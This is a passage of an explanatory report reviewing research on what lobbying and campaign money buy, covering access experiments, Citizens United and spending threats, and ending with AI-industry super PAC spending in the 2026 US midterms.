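The economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, whose work de Figueiredo and Richter describe, found another sign that connections matter. When a politician moves to a committee that deals with different subjects, lobbyists connected to that politician tend to switch subjects too, for example from health to defence. But the economists also found that specialists were more likely than other lobbyists to have access to politicians of the opposite party, which suggests that expertise has value as well.

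This evidence weakens the defence that lobbying supplies information, but doesn't refute it. An aide may reasonably trust facts more when they come from a former colleague. Still, a small firm with equally good facts but no such contact will find it harder to get a hearing. The studies also measure what clients pay, which could be for access that rarely changes a law.

Some evidence links lobbying and access to politicians with financial gains. De Figueiredo and Richter describe a study by de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman of universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are sums that Congress sets aside for a named recipient. Universities may lobby more because they expect to win more, so the study compared universities whose lobbying differed because of their overhead rates. The overhead rate is the extra share of each grant that a university receives for its running costs. A higher rate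 makes a grant more valuable and so encourages lobbying, but members of Congress don't set it. Lobbying brought in significantly larger earmarks only if the university's own representative sat on an appropriations committee, which decides how to spend public money.

### Staff who misread the voters

Lobbyists deal mostly with legislators' staff, and may affect what the staff believe about voters. For a 2019 article, *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional staff what people in their districts and states thought, and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. The staff were often wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had a more distorted picture of public opinion.

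If lobbying causes staff to misjudge voters, it can shift policy without any favour or change of principle, because a legislator trying to follow her constituents will act on a mistaken idea of what they want. But an aide who already believes that voters dislike regulation may choose to talk to business groups, and the survey also found that aides' own opinions influenced their estimates of what voters want. The survey is stronger evidence that staff misjudge voters than that lobbyists cause the mistakes.

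### Grants to nonprofits

Companies can also gain influence through charity. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues 2018) examined grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell for a time. PAC contributions followed the same pattern. The paper estimated that about 7 per cent of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, an amount more than twice what companies gave through PACs.

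*Hall of Mirrors*, a 2021 paper by the same four economists and Brad Hackinen, examines corporate grants to nonprofits and comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2015. A federal agency must usually publish a draft rule and invite comments before issuing the final version. Regulators might reasonably give extra weight to a point made by both a company and an apparently independent charity. The economists found that soon after receiving a company's grant, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's than those of other nonprofits were. When a company's recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also more similar to the company's own comments.

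Suppose Larkfield's foundation gives $50,000 to a charity for people with lung disease, which then tells the regulator that a slower phase-out of solvents would protect patients from untested substitutes. The charity may sincerely believe this. Companies naturally give to groups that agree with them, and a grant may let a small charity afford to write a comment it already wanted to write. The regulator may also agree with the company because the argument is strong. But even an honest charity can mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the grant and treats the charity's comment as independent of the company's. Disclosing the grant would address that without stopping anyone from speaking.

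### Why it is easier to stop a law than to pass one

A bill needs committee approval, floor time and a majority in both houses of Congress, and then the president's signature. Opponents can stop it at any of these stages. Suppose a bill has to clear five stages, with a 70 per cent chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. A supporter who makes one stage certain raises that chance to 24 per cent, while an opponent who blocks the bill at that stage reduces it to zero.

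Baumgartner and colleagues give other reasons. A proposal can die because legislators don't have time to get to it, as the phone tax bill did. Opponents can simply warn that the consequences of a change are unknown. Opponents were also almost always united, while supporters of change were divided among rival proposals on 22 of the 98 issues.

In Kang's model, money also appears to work better for opponents of a policy than for its supporters. A single coalition that spent $3 million could raise the chance of a policy it liked by at most 0.05 percentage points, but lower the chance of one it disliked by up to 1.2 points. Kang notes, however, that the difference may disappear with a different assumption about how spending affects the odds. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that Meng and Rode found a similar gap on the 2009 climate bill,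 where lobbying by companies that expected to lose money was more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain.

This matters for new regulation because a company that opposes a new rule only has to keep things as they are, and even a delay is valuable. If a stricter solvent law would cost Larkfield $20 million a year, each year of delay is worth about 13 times the $1.5 million it spends annually on lobbyists. The households that would benefit from the law have to keep campaigning until it passes.

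Businesses lose the advantage once a rule they dislike exists, because they must then win the change themselves. Small oil refiners failed to soften a rule that cut the sulphur in petrol by 90 per cent, and banks repeatedly failed to get credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders owned by their members, restricted. A young industry such as artificial intelligence has few rules of its own, so its companies usually start by defending the status quo. But if they ask Congress to override state laws, they face the same obstacles as anyone else seeking change.

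Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying. When Baumgartner and colleagues wrote, American banks earned fees on student loans that the government guaranteed, and they had defended this arrangement in one Congress after another. Students could sometimes win better terms, but the starting point favoured the banks. A study of any single dispute could have found the two sides evenly matched while missing the advantage the banks already had. Policy change is often large when it does come, and in 2010 Congress ended the guarantees for new loans.

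### What a good test would need

The ideal experiment for measuring what companies gain from lobbying would choose at random which companies could lobby on which proposals, then compare the results. Nobody can run this experiment at scale in a real legislature, and de Figueiredo and Richter describe the weaknesses of the alternatives. Companies choose to lobby when they expect to succeed, so successful lobbying may reflect good judgement about which proposals to lobby on. They also use other kinds of influence that researchers cannot see. A company that lobbies one year has a 92 per cent chance of lobbying the next, so researchers have few opportunities to observe what happens when a company starts or stops.

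The most convincing studies therefore use events that companies did not control, such as a senator's departure. These studies measure the value of a particular connection better than the value of lobbying as a whole. To measure lobbying as a whole, researchers would also need to know how much each company spent on each proposal and whom its lobbyists met, and American disclosure reports provide neither. Researchers would have to record the wording of laws as well as whether they passed, and include proposals that never reached a bill.

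They would also need more time, because a four-year study can easily miss gains won before it began. If a company won a tax break in 1995 and defended it in 2000, the study would record only that nothing had changed. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the 98 issues to ask whether the original winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups.

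## What does campaign money buy?

Lobbyists try to influence politicians who already hold office, but campaign money can also affect who wins office. A donor might hope for a legislator's vote, a meeting, the election of a friendly candidate, or the silence of a politician who fears an advertising campaign against her. Researchers know much more about some of these outcomes than others, because votes are publicly recorded while a politician's silence leaves almost no record.

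### Votes

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns spent about $200 million that year, while federal spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions to the companies and people they affected. If campaign money could buy policy, companies should have given far more.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found the same puzzle 30 years later. Defence companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. Another economist's estimates implied that $192,000 from sugar producers had saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or more than $26,000 for each dollar given. Yet 40 per cent of the *Fortune* 500, the largest American companies, had no PAC.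 Only 4 per cent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit, and the average was $1,700.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions buy few votes. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and voting in Congress, and in about three quarters of the tests money made no detectable difference or was associated with less support for the donor. They also ran their own test, using the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994. The scores measured how often members voted the Chamber's way, on a scale of 0 to 100. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's score by at most two points, while a change in the party holding the seat changed it by more than 30. When they compared each member's scores only with that member's scores in other years, the effect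 of money disappeared.

They argue that most donors do not give as an investment. About 21 million people gave money in the 2000 election, an average of $115 each, probably for much the same reasons people give to charity. Even 94 top executives at 12 large companies gave only about 0.05 per cent of their pay, close to the share of national income that the country spent on campaigns. Companies' PACs did seem to give as an investment, but politicians could raise enough elsewhere to refuse PAC money.

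That explanation fits the present less well. In 2024, 100 billionaire donors gave $2.6 billion, nearly 20 per cent of all election spending, according to *15 Years After Citizens United* (2025) from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. A politician cannot easily replace one of these donors with people who give $115.

Comparing donations with votes can also make money look more or less powerful than it is. Companies give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes it look more powerful. But suppose Larkfield Chemicals has ten reliable allies in the House, who back it 90 per cent of the time. It gives only to ten doubtful members, and the money raises their support from 20 to 40 per cent. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that the members who took Larkfield's money backed it much less often. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate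 Access to Congressional Officials*, suggest that this could explain some of the studies that found no effect. Following the same member over time helps, but a company may give more just when a member's support is slipping.

Share prices provide a broader test, because investors should value any favour a company expects, whether or not it involves a vote. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used them in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), a study of nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies that they summarise for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In very close elections, they compared companies that had given only to the winner with companies that had given only to the loser. Luck largely settles such elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Their share prices moved almost identically after the results came in, including in Senate elections, governors'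 elections and elections after *Citizens United*. A second test, which used betting odds to track Senate candidates' chances during the campaign, gave nearly the same result.

Fowler and his co-authors can rule out that electing one more politician a company funded raises its value by more than 0.3 per cent on average. But for a company worth $20 billion, that is $60 million, and its PAC can give a candidate only $10,000 for the primary and general elections together. A favour worth $1 million would be worth 100 times that contribution and still be far too small to show up in the share price. The study is good evidence that a contribution to a typical winner doesn't greatly increase a company's value. It is weaker evidence on whether contributions are worth making, and it does not cover super PACs, which can spend thousands of times as much.

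Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, studied close special elections, which fill seats that become vacant between regular elections, and got a very different result. Companies that had backed the winner did better than those that had backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of their value. Special elections make a clean test because fewer other races happen at the same time. But close ones are rare, and it is hard to see why one seat in Congress would be worth at least $340 million to a $20 billion company, so the larger study deserves more weight.

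Contributions may buy more where a single politician can do more for a single company. A mayor can steer a contract to a particular builder, whereas a member of Congress mostly votes on rules that cover a whole industry. In *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections*, Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto (2026) studied close mayoral elections in Brazil. Companies with ties to the winner became substantially more likely to get public contracts, and the contracts were worth more. Besides donations, the ties included supplying the campaign and having an owner who belonged to one of the mayor's allied parties.

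### Access

Companies tend to give more to legislators on committees that matter to them, which suggests that they expect contributions to help them gain access. But this doesn't show that they would have been denied access without contributing, because legislators like to meet their allies, and allies also tend to be donors.

Kalla and Broockman ran the first randomised field experiment on what campaign money buys. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action wanted members of Congress to support a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, it found about a dozen of its members who had given to political campaigns and would attend a meeting. All 191 representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. Kalla and Broockman sorted their offices into groups of three with similar voting records, districts and seniority. They randomly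 chose one office in each group to receive an email requesting a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email, except that it described the attendees as "local constituents".

| Who the group met | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
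| Any senior official, including those above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether CREDO got a meeting, but a large difference to whom it met. Eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. Although these numbers are small, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The gap for members of Congress alone is less certain and would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

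The emails did not name the attendees or say they had given to the member in question. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman point out that these were ordinary donors, and that large donors presumably find it much easier to be heard. That seems likely, but the experiment did not include any large donors.

The experiment also tested only whether telling an office about donations buys access, not whether donating itself does, since everyone involved had already donated. An office might, for example, have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The study covered one party, one group and one bill, and it can't show whether the meetings changed anything. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during that time, in equal proportions from the two experimental conditions.

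In another experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better. The two results are compatible because officials have a legal duty to answer records requests, and a clerk who helps one person can still help the next. A chief of staff has little free time, so meeting a donor leaves less time for other people.

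This kind of access matters to people who believe in equal opportunity for influence. CREDO's members cared about the same bill and wanted the same half-hour meeting whichever email went out, but they met with more senior people when the office knew they had money to give.

### Elections

The candidate who spends more usually wins, but that alone doesn't show that money decides elections. Ansolabehere and colleagues note that business PACs give according to a candidate's chances of winning. Suppose donors always give ten times as much to whoever leads the polls, and the leader wins 90 of 100 races. The better-funded candidate will then win 90 per cent of the time, even if spending has no effect.

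Television advertising allows a better test. Stations sell airtime by media market, and the border between two markets often runs between neighbouring counties with similar voters. People on one side may see hundreds more adverts for a candidate than people on the other. The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw used these borders, along with changes over time across all counties, to estimate how much candidates in elections from 2000 to 2018 gained by airing 100 more adverts than their opponents in the last two months of the campaign. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* describes their conclusions.

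| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 more adverts |
|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 points |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points |

An advert for a state treasurer had more than ten times the effect on the vote of one for a president. Most voters already have firm opinions about presidential candidates, but nearly half of those surveyed could not say whether their House candidates were liberal or conservative. The adverts seemed to work mainly by changing opinions of the candidates rather than by getting more of one party's supporters to vote.

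These effects are small, and Vavreck told The New Republic that they fade quickly, but they can still decide a close race. By the study's estimates, a Senate candidate gains a vote for about $200, so a $2 million advantage would bring roughly 10,000 votes. Such an advantage is hard to get because the two sides usually match each other's advertising. A donor's $10 million may only cancel the other side's $10 million, but a side that stopped spending would risk giving its opponent the advantage.

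The study covered only general elections, but its explanation implies that money should matter more in primaries. In a general election, voters who know nothing else about the candidates can still go by party, but candidates in a party primary all belong to the same one. Fewer people pay attention to primaries, and a candidate often has no wealthy opponents whose spending would offset a sudden burst of adverts. In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary also decides who goes to Congress. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and the AI super PACs that followed it have spent heavily in such primaries.

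### State policy after *Citizens United*

Before 2010, 23 states banned companies, and in most cases unions, from spending independently on state elections. *Citizens United* ended these bans and left the law in the other 27 states unchanged, so researchers could compare how politics changed in the two groups. Donors did not choose which states were affected, which removes much of the problem that donors tend to back likely winners. If campaign money only reflected a candidate's popularity, lifting the bans should have changed nothing.

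The usual method compares the change in states that had bans with the change elsewhere. If Republicans' share of victories rose from 48 to 58 per cent in states that had bans and from 50 to 56 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ruling would be the ten-point gain minus the six-point gain, or four points. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) found that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house race by about four points, and by ten or more in several states. The Monkey Cage's *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (2017) reports similar work by other researchers, who found that the ruling added five points to the party's share of seats in state legislatures.

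North Carolina may be an example. An early version of the study, *Money Talks* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams 2012), reports that outside groups spent $2.6 million on the state's 2010 elections, nearly 92 per cent of it to help Republicans. Three groups linked to Art Pope, who ran a chain of discount shops, supplied 72 per cent of the money. Republicans won 20 of the 27 races those groups targeted, and took both chambers of the legislature for the first time since 1870. But Pope's groups presumably picked races they thought Republicans could win, so the 20 victories alone are weak evidence that the money changed the results.

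Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, asked whether the ruling changed laws as well as elections. They compared each state that had lost a ban with a weighted mix of unaffected states whose policies had moved in the same way from 2000 to 2009, and tracked the difference up to 2016. Corporate income tax rates were about 4 per cent lower than expected, and about 8 per cent lower in the eight states that had banned spending by companies but not unions. A 4 per cent cut would take a rate of 7 per cent to about 6.7 per cent. Laws on lawsuits also moved in companies' favour, for example by limiting damages.

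The ruling had no clear effect on abortion, gun control or the government's power to seize private property. Republican victories alone would probably have changed abortion and gun laws too, so the pattern fits corporate influence better than a general turn to the right. However, the estimate for abortion was uncertain and leaned in a conservative direction.

Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2023), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, looked at the same ruling over ten years and found no statistically significant effect on tax rates, tax breaks or tax revenue. Their results do not rule out a moderate effect on tax rates, so a 4 per cent cut may be too small for their method to detect. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2023), they suggest that large companies may not have needed lower rates, since they already avoid most state taxes, or that the bans may never have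 limited companies' influence. The evidence that the ruling helped Republicans is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed policy.

The election results are also uncertain because *Money Talks* could include only one election after the ruling, and 2010 was a very good year for Republicans nationwide. Comparing states with and without bans removes a national swing only if the swing would have been equally strong in both groups. For example, voters in Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, which all had bans, may have turned against Democrats for other reasons. CBS News' *Citizens United ruling has boosted Republicans in state races* quotes Klumpp and his co-authors on company-funded efforts to elect Republicans in nine states that year. Republicans' chances rose significantly in all of them except Pennsylvania. This pattern supports their account, but most states published too little about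 independent spending to check it race by race.

In many states, legislators elected in 2010 drew new electoral maps the following year. *Did Citizens United Cause Democratic Backsliding?* argues that the ruling tipped several close elections to Republicans in time for them to draw maps in their own favour. If so, some of the ruling's later effects came from the maps and would have continued even if companies had stopped spending.

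Independent spending also grew by 48 per cent in states that had never had bans, compared with 127 per cent in states that lost them, according to Gilens and colleagues. *Independent Spending in State Supreme Court Elections After Citizens United* found that state laws alone could not explain the growth, and that pro-business groups had apparently become less active while pro-union groups became more so. If the *Citizens United* ruling encouraged spending everywhere, comparing the two groups of states will understate its effect.

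### Fear

Even in the states that lost their bans, independent spending by companies and unions came to only about a fifth of what candidates for governor and the legislature raised. Gilens and colleagues think companies may not need to spend much, as long as politicians know they could.

Chamon and Kaplan's *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) models this idea formally. In older models, an interest group offers a candidate money in return for support. In this one, the group's decision also depends on what the candidate's opponent does, so the group can threaten to fund the opponent.

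Suppose two candidates, Alder and Birch, are level in a Senate race. Larkfield opposes a new solvent rule and has a super PAC with $5 million. It will spend the money on whichever candidate opposes the rule, if the other supports it. If both take the same side, it will spend nothing. The adverts would add ten percentage points to the favoured candidate's chance of winning, but opposing the rule would cost four points because it is unpopular. Alder's chances are then:

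| | Birch opposes the rule | Birch supports the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder opposes the rule** | 50% | 56% |
| **Alder supports the rule** | 44% | 50% |

Alder and Birch each do better by opposing the rule, whatever the other does. Both therefore oppose it, and each still has a 50 per cent chance, the same as if both had supported it. Larkfield gets its way without spending any money. Chamon and Kaplan compare this to the prisoner's dilemma in an earlier draft, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004). In that game theory puzzle, two people acting in their own interests end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

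The model offers an answer to Tullock's puzzle. Campaign money looks small next to the policies at stake because groups spend only a small part of what they threaten to spend. A limit on spending can therefore matter even to groups that never come near it. When a company could give an opponent only $10,000 through its PAC, the threat was weak. A super PAC can threaten to spend $10 million, and it can make the same threat in many races at once because it expects to carry it out in only a few. Kolodny worries about this kind of standing power.

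If Alder leads by 30 points, the threat to fund Birch is empty, and Larkfield has to pay Alder for her support. The model therefore predicts that groups seeking a narrow favour will give mostly to candidates who are sure to win, and to only one side in each race. It also predicts that groups with broad aims will spend more in close races. Chamon and Kaplan checked these predictions against campaign data and found that they held. But this does not establish fear as the cause, because the same pattern would appear if companies simply paid for access to people who were likely to hold office, as their PACs seem to do.

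Threats can also come from legislators. Ansolabehere and colleagues mention models in which legislators hint at new regulation or hostile hearings unless companies contribute. Companies may then pay a lot just to be left alone, and heavy spending would be a sign of their weakness.

Kalla and Broockman borrow a comparison from other researchers to show why the influence of campaign money is hard to measure. Police who studied only the robberies in which someone fired a gun would conclude that guns play little part in robbery. It is just as easy to overestimate influence, because a group whose threat to spend frightens every politician and a group that frightens none can both spend nothing. Anyone who claims that a company has more influence than its spending would indicate needs other evidence.

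One way to test whether the threat of campaign spending influences legislators would be to compare those who are more and less exposed to it. A legislator who has announced her retirement has nothing to fear from a super PAC, and a member in a safe seat has less to fear once the deadline for primary challengers has passed. Suppose a well-funded group spends $10 million to defeat a senator who supported a bill it disliked. If the threat works, colleagues who still face a primary should become less willing to support similar bills, while those who are retiring should change little. If both groups became less willing by similar amounts, a better explanation would be that the defeat had changed their view of what voters wanted.

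Researchers could run another test in the states that lost their bans in 2010, by looking for policy changes where companies gained the right to spend but hardly used it. Gilens and colleagues took a step in that direction by finding policy changes at the state level, but they did not separate legislators who saw money spent in their races from those who didn't. Votes alone would be a poor measure, because a frightened legislator may never introduce a bill. Researchers would also need to track bills that members drafted and dropped, or sponsored in earlier years and then abandoned.

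In an experiment modelled on Kalla and Broockman's, a group that runs campaign adverts could mention them in a random half of its letters to legislators. This would directly test whether the threat of adverts affects how legislators respond. However, few groups would want a record of having made such a threat, and a letter that came too close to demanding official action in return for money could break the law.

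## What did AI developers and their investors spend on elections, and with what result?

AI companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 midterms to elect friendly candidates and, according to their critics, to frighten the others. AI super PACs put about $79 million into 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

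### The crypto model

The plan came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose companies and investors funded a super PAC called Fairshake for the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a very large fund, punished candidates who opposed the rules its donors wanted, and gave money to actual or possible allies in both parties (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost his seat after Fairshake spent about $40 million against him. That year Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

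Fairshake worked through one affiliate for each party, and its adverts were mostly about subjects other than cryptocurrency. The largest AI network copied both practices. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, the network's adverts praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while in Texas they called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the network spent about $372,000 airing an advert for Gober that never explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence.

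### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million in announced support (Fortune, 2025). It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override stronger state laws. Its affiliate Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. A third affiliate, Building the Future, began running adverts in favour of data centres in mid-October 2026. The network also includes a social welfare nonprofit, Build American AI.

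Nearly all the money in Leading the Future's public filings came from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. It lists $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. All other outside donors to the network's super PACs gave less than $1 million in total.

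These were personal gifts, but the tracker groups donors by company, which can make the Brockmans' $25 million look like OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes that the two are so separate. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting up the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work, and that the corporate funders "all have a say".

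Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. No filing contradicts this, and Leamer may have used the company's name to mean Brockman. But the nonprofit's donor list is private, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

The Brockmans had promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). By October 2026, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give the second half because the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI employees.

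### Public First, Meta and others

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes blocking state laws unless adequate federal ones replace them. The two networks agree on more than their adverts suggest. Both accept some rules and want to protect children online, according to an article on the website of the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman.

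Public First has a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave over $2 million in total, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

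Sledge reports that Anthropic has given money to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that none of it goes to elections. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then spending heavily on a New York primary. That money may have come from the nonprofit's other donors, whom it does not name. But even a restricted gift can free up money for elections if it covers costs that other donors' money would otherwise have covered.

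Meta has spent company money on elections, mostly at the state level. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Meta funds super PACs aimed at AI policy in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google back another for California's legislative races. Meta's committees also divide by party. For example, Forge the Future supports Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats in Illinois. Early in 2026, Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state politics. The $79 million total excludes this spending because it covers only Congress.

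It also leaves out Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI through his company SpaceX. He spent an estimated $474 million supporting Republicans, according to The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026). That is six times what all the AI super PACs together spent on congressional races. Musk has many interests besides AI, and nobody can say how much of the money served his interest in AI.

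### Pledged, received and spent

News reports about the AI industry's war chest often give very different figures, mostly because they measure different things.

| Sum | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Support that Leading the Future announced in August 2025 | Fortune |
| Over $140 million | What the network said it and its affiliates had raised by April 2026 | Axios |
| About $76 million | What its super PACs received from outside donors | Citation Needed, without internal transfers |
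| $37.6 million | What they spent for or against congressional candidates | Citation Needed |
| About $79 million | What all AI super PACs spent on congressional seats | Stan |
| Over $180 million | What AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |

The tracker lists the network's receipts as $80.8 million, but that total appears to count $5 million twice. NOTUS (2026) found that all but $500,000 of Think Big's reported income was a transfer from Leading the Future.

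The network's own figure of over $140 million is nearly twice what its filings show. The difference was probably part promised money, such as the Brockmans' second $25 million, and part money in the nonprofit. At the end of 2025 the network said it had $70 million in hand, while its three super PACs reported about $50 million. The other $20 million was presumably held by the nonprofit, Build American AI. NOTUS explains that such a nonprofit can run adverts about named candidates without reporting its donors, as long as it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat".

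Transformer reports that the nonprofit admitted one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on the social network X.

### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who funds them. On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission. According to the group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), each super PAC had reported paying almost all its money to a single company, formed shortly after the super PAC itself, for many different kinds of services. The group argues that these were shell companies that hid the real suppliers.

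Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October, American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to one of them, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had reported paying $21.3 million to the other, Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's article.

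The complaint concerns the advertising firms, pollsters and consultants who did the work, not the donors, who are named in the filings. If voters cannot see these names, they cannot tell, for example, whether a consultant also works for a candidate's campaign, which could be a sign of illegal coordination. Leading the Future has said that its methods are legal. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint and could not do so without a quorum.

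### The Bores race

The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in central Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner could expect to go to Congress. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. An early advert against him warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

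Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. WYSU also puts the two networks' combined spending at over $23 million, and the total from all AI and tech groups at over $29 million. That total includes $3.3 million from You Can Push Back, a pro-Bores super PAC set up by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Sledge, using the same federal records, counts $21.3 million for the two networks, or 42 per cent of everything they spent in primaries.

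Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. This was not a clear win for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. The network spent nothing against him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer who noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result and took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused it. Transformer reports that the network later endorsed the RAISE Act.

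No one can tell how Bores would have done without the money. His supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, and WYSU's reporters thought the many adverts mainly made him better known in a crowded field. He might have finished lower if both networks had stayed out of the race. He might have won if Leading the Future alone had stayed out, but only if its adverts lost him more votes than the publicity gained him.

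### The general election

After June the AI networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculated that by 26 October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. The networks also wanted friends in both parties, so they had little to gain by joining the races that decide which party controls Congress.

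The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Reported spending on the race was nearly $4.1 million in White's article the morning after the election, $4.8 million in Stan's article and $5.2 million on the tracker. Late filings probably explain much of the difference. Some of the money paid for Graham's primary runoff.

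White's article lists the other competitive races in which AI money played a part.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
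| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Won |
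| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, from You Can Push Back | Rutinel won |

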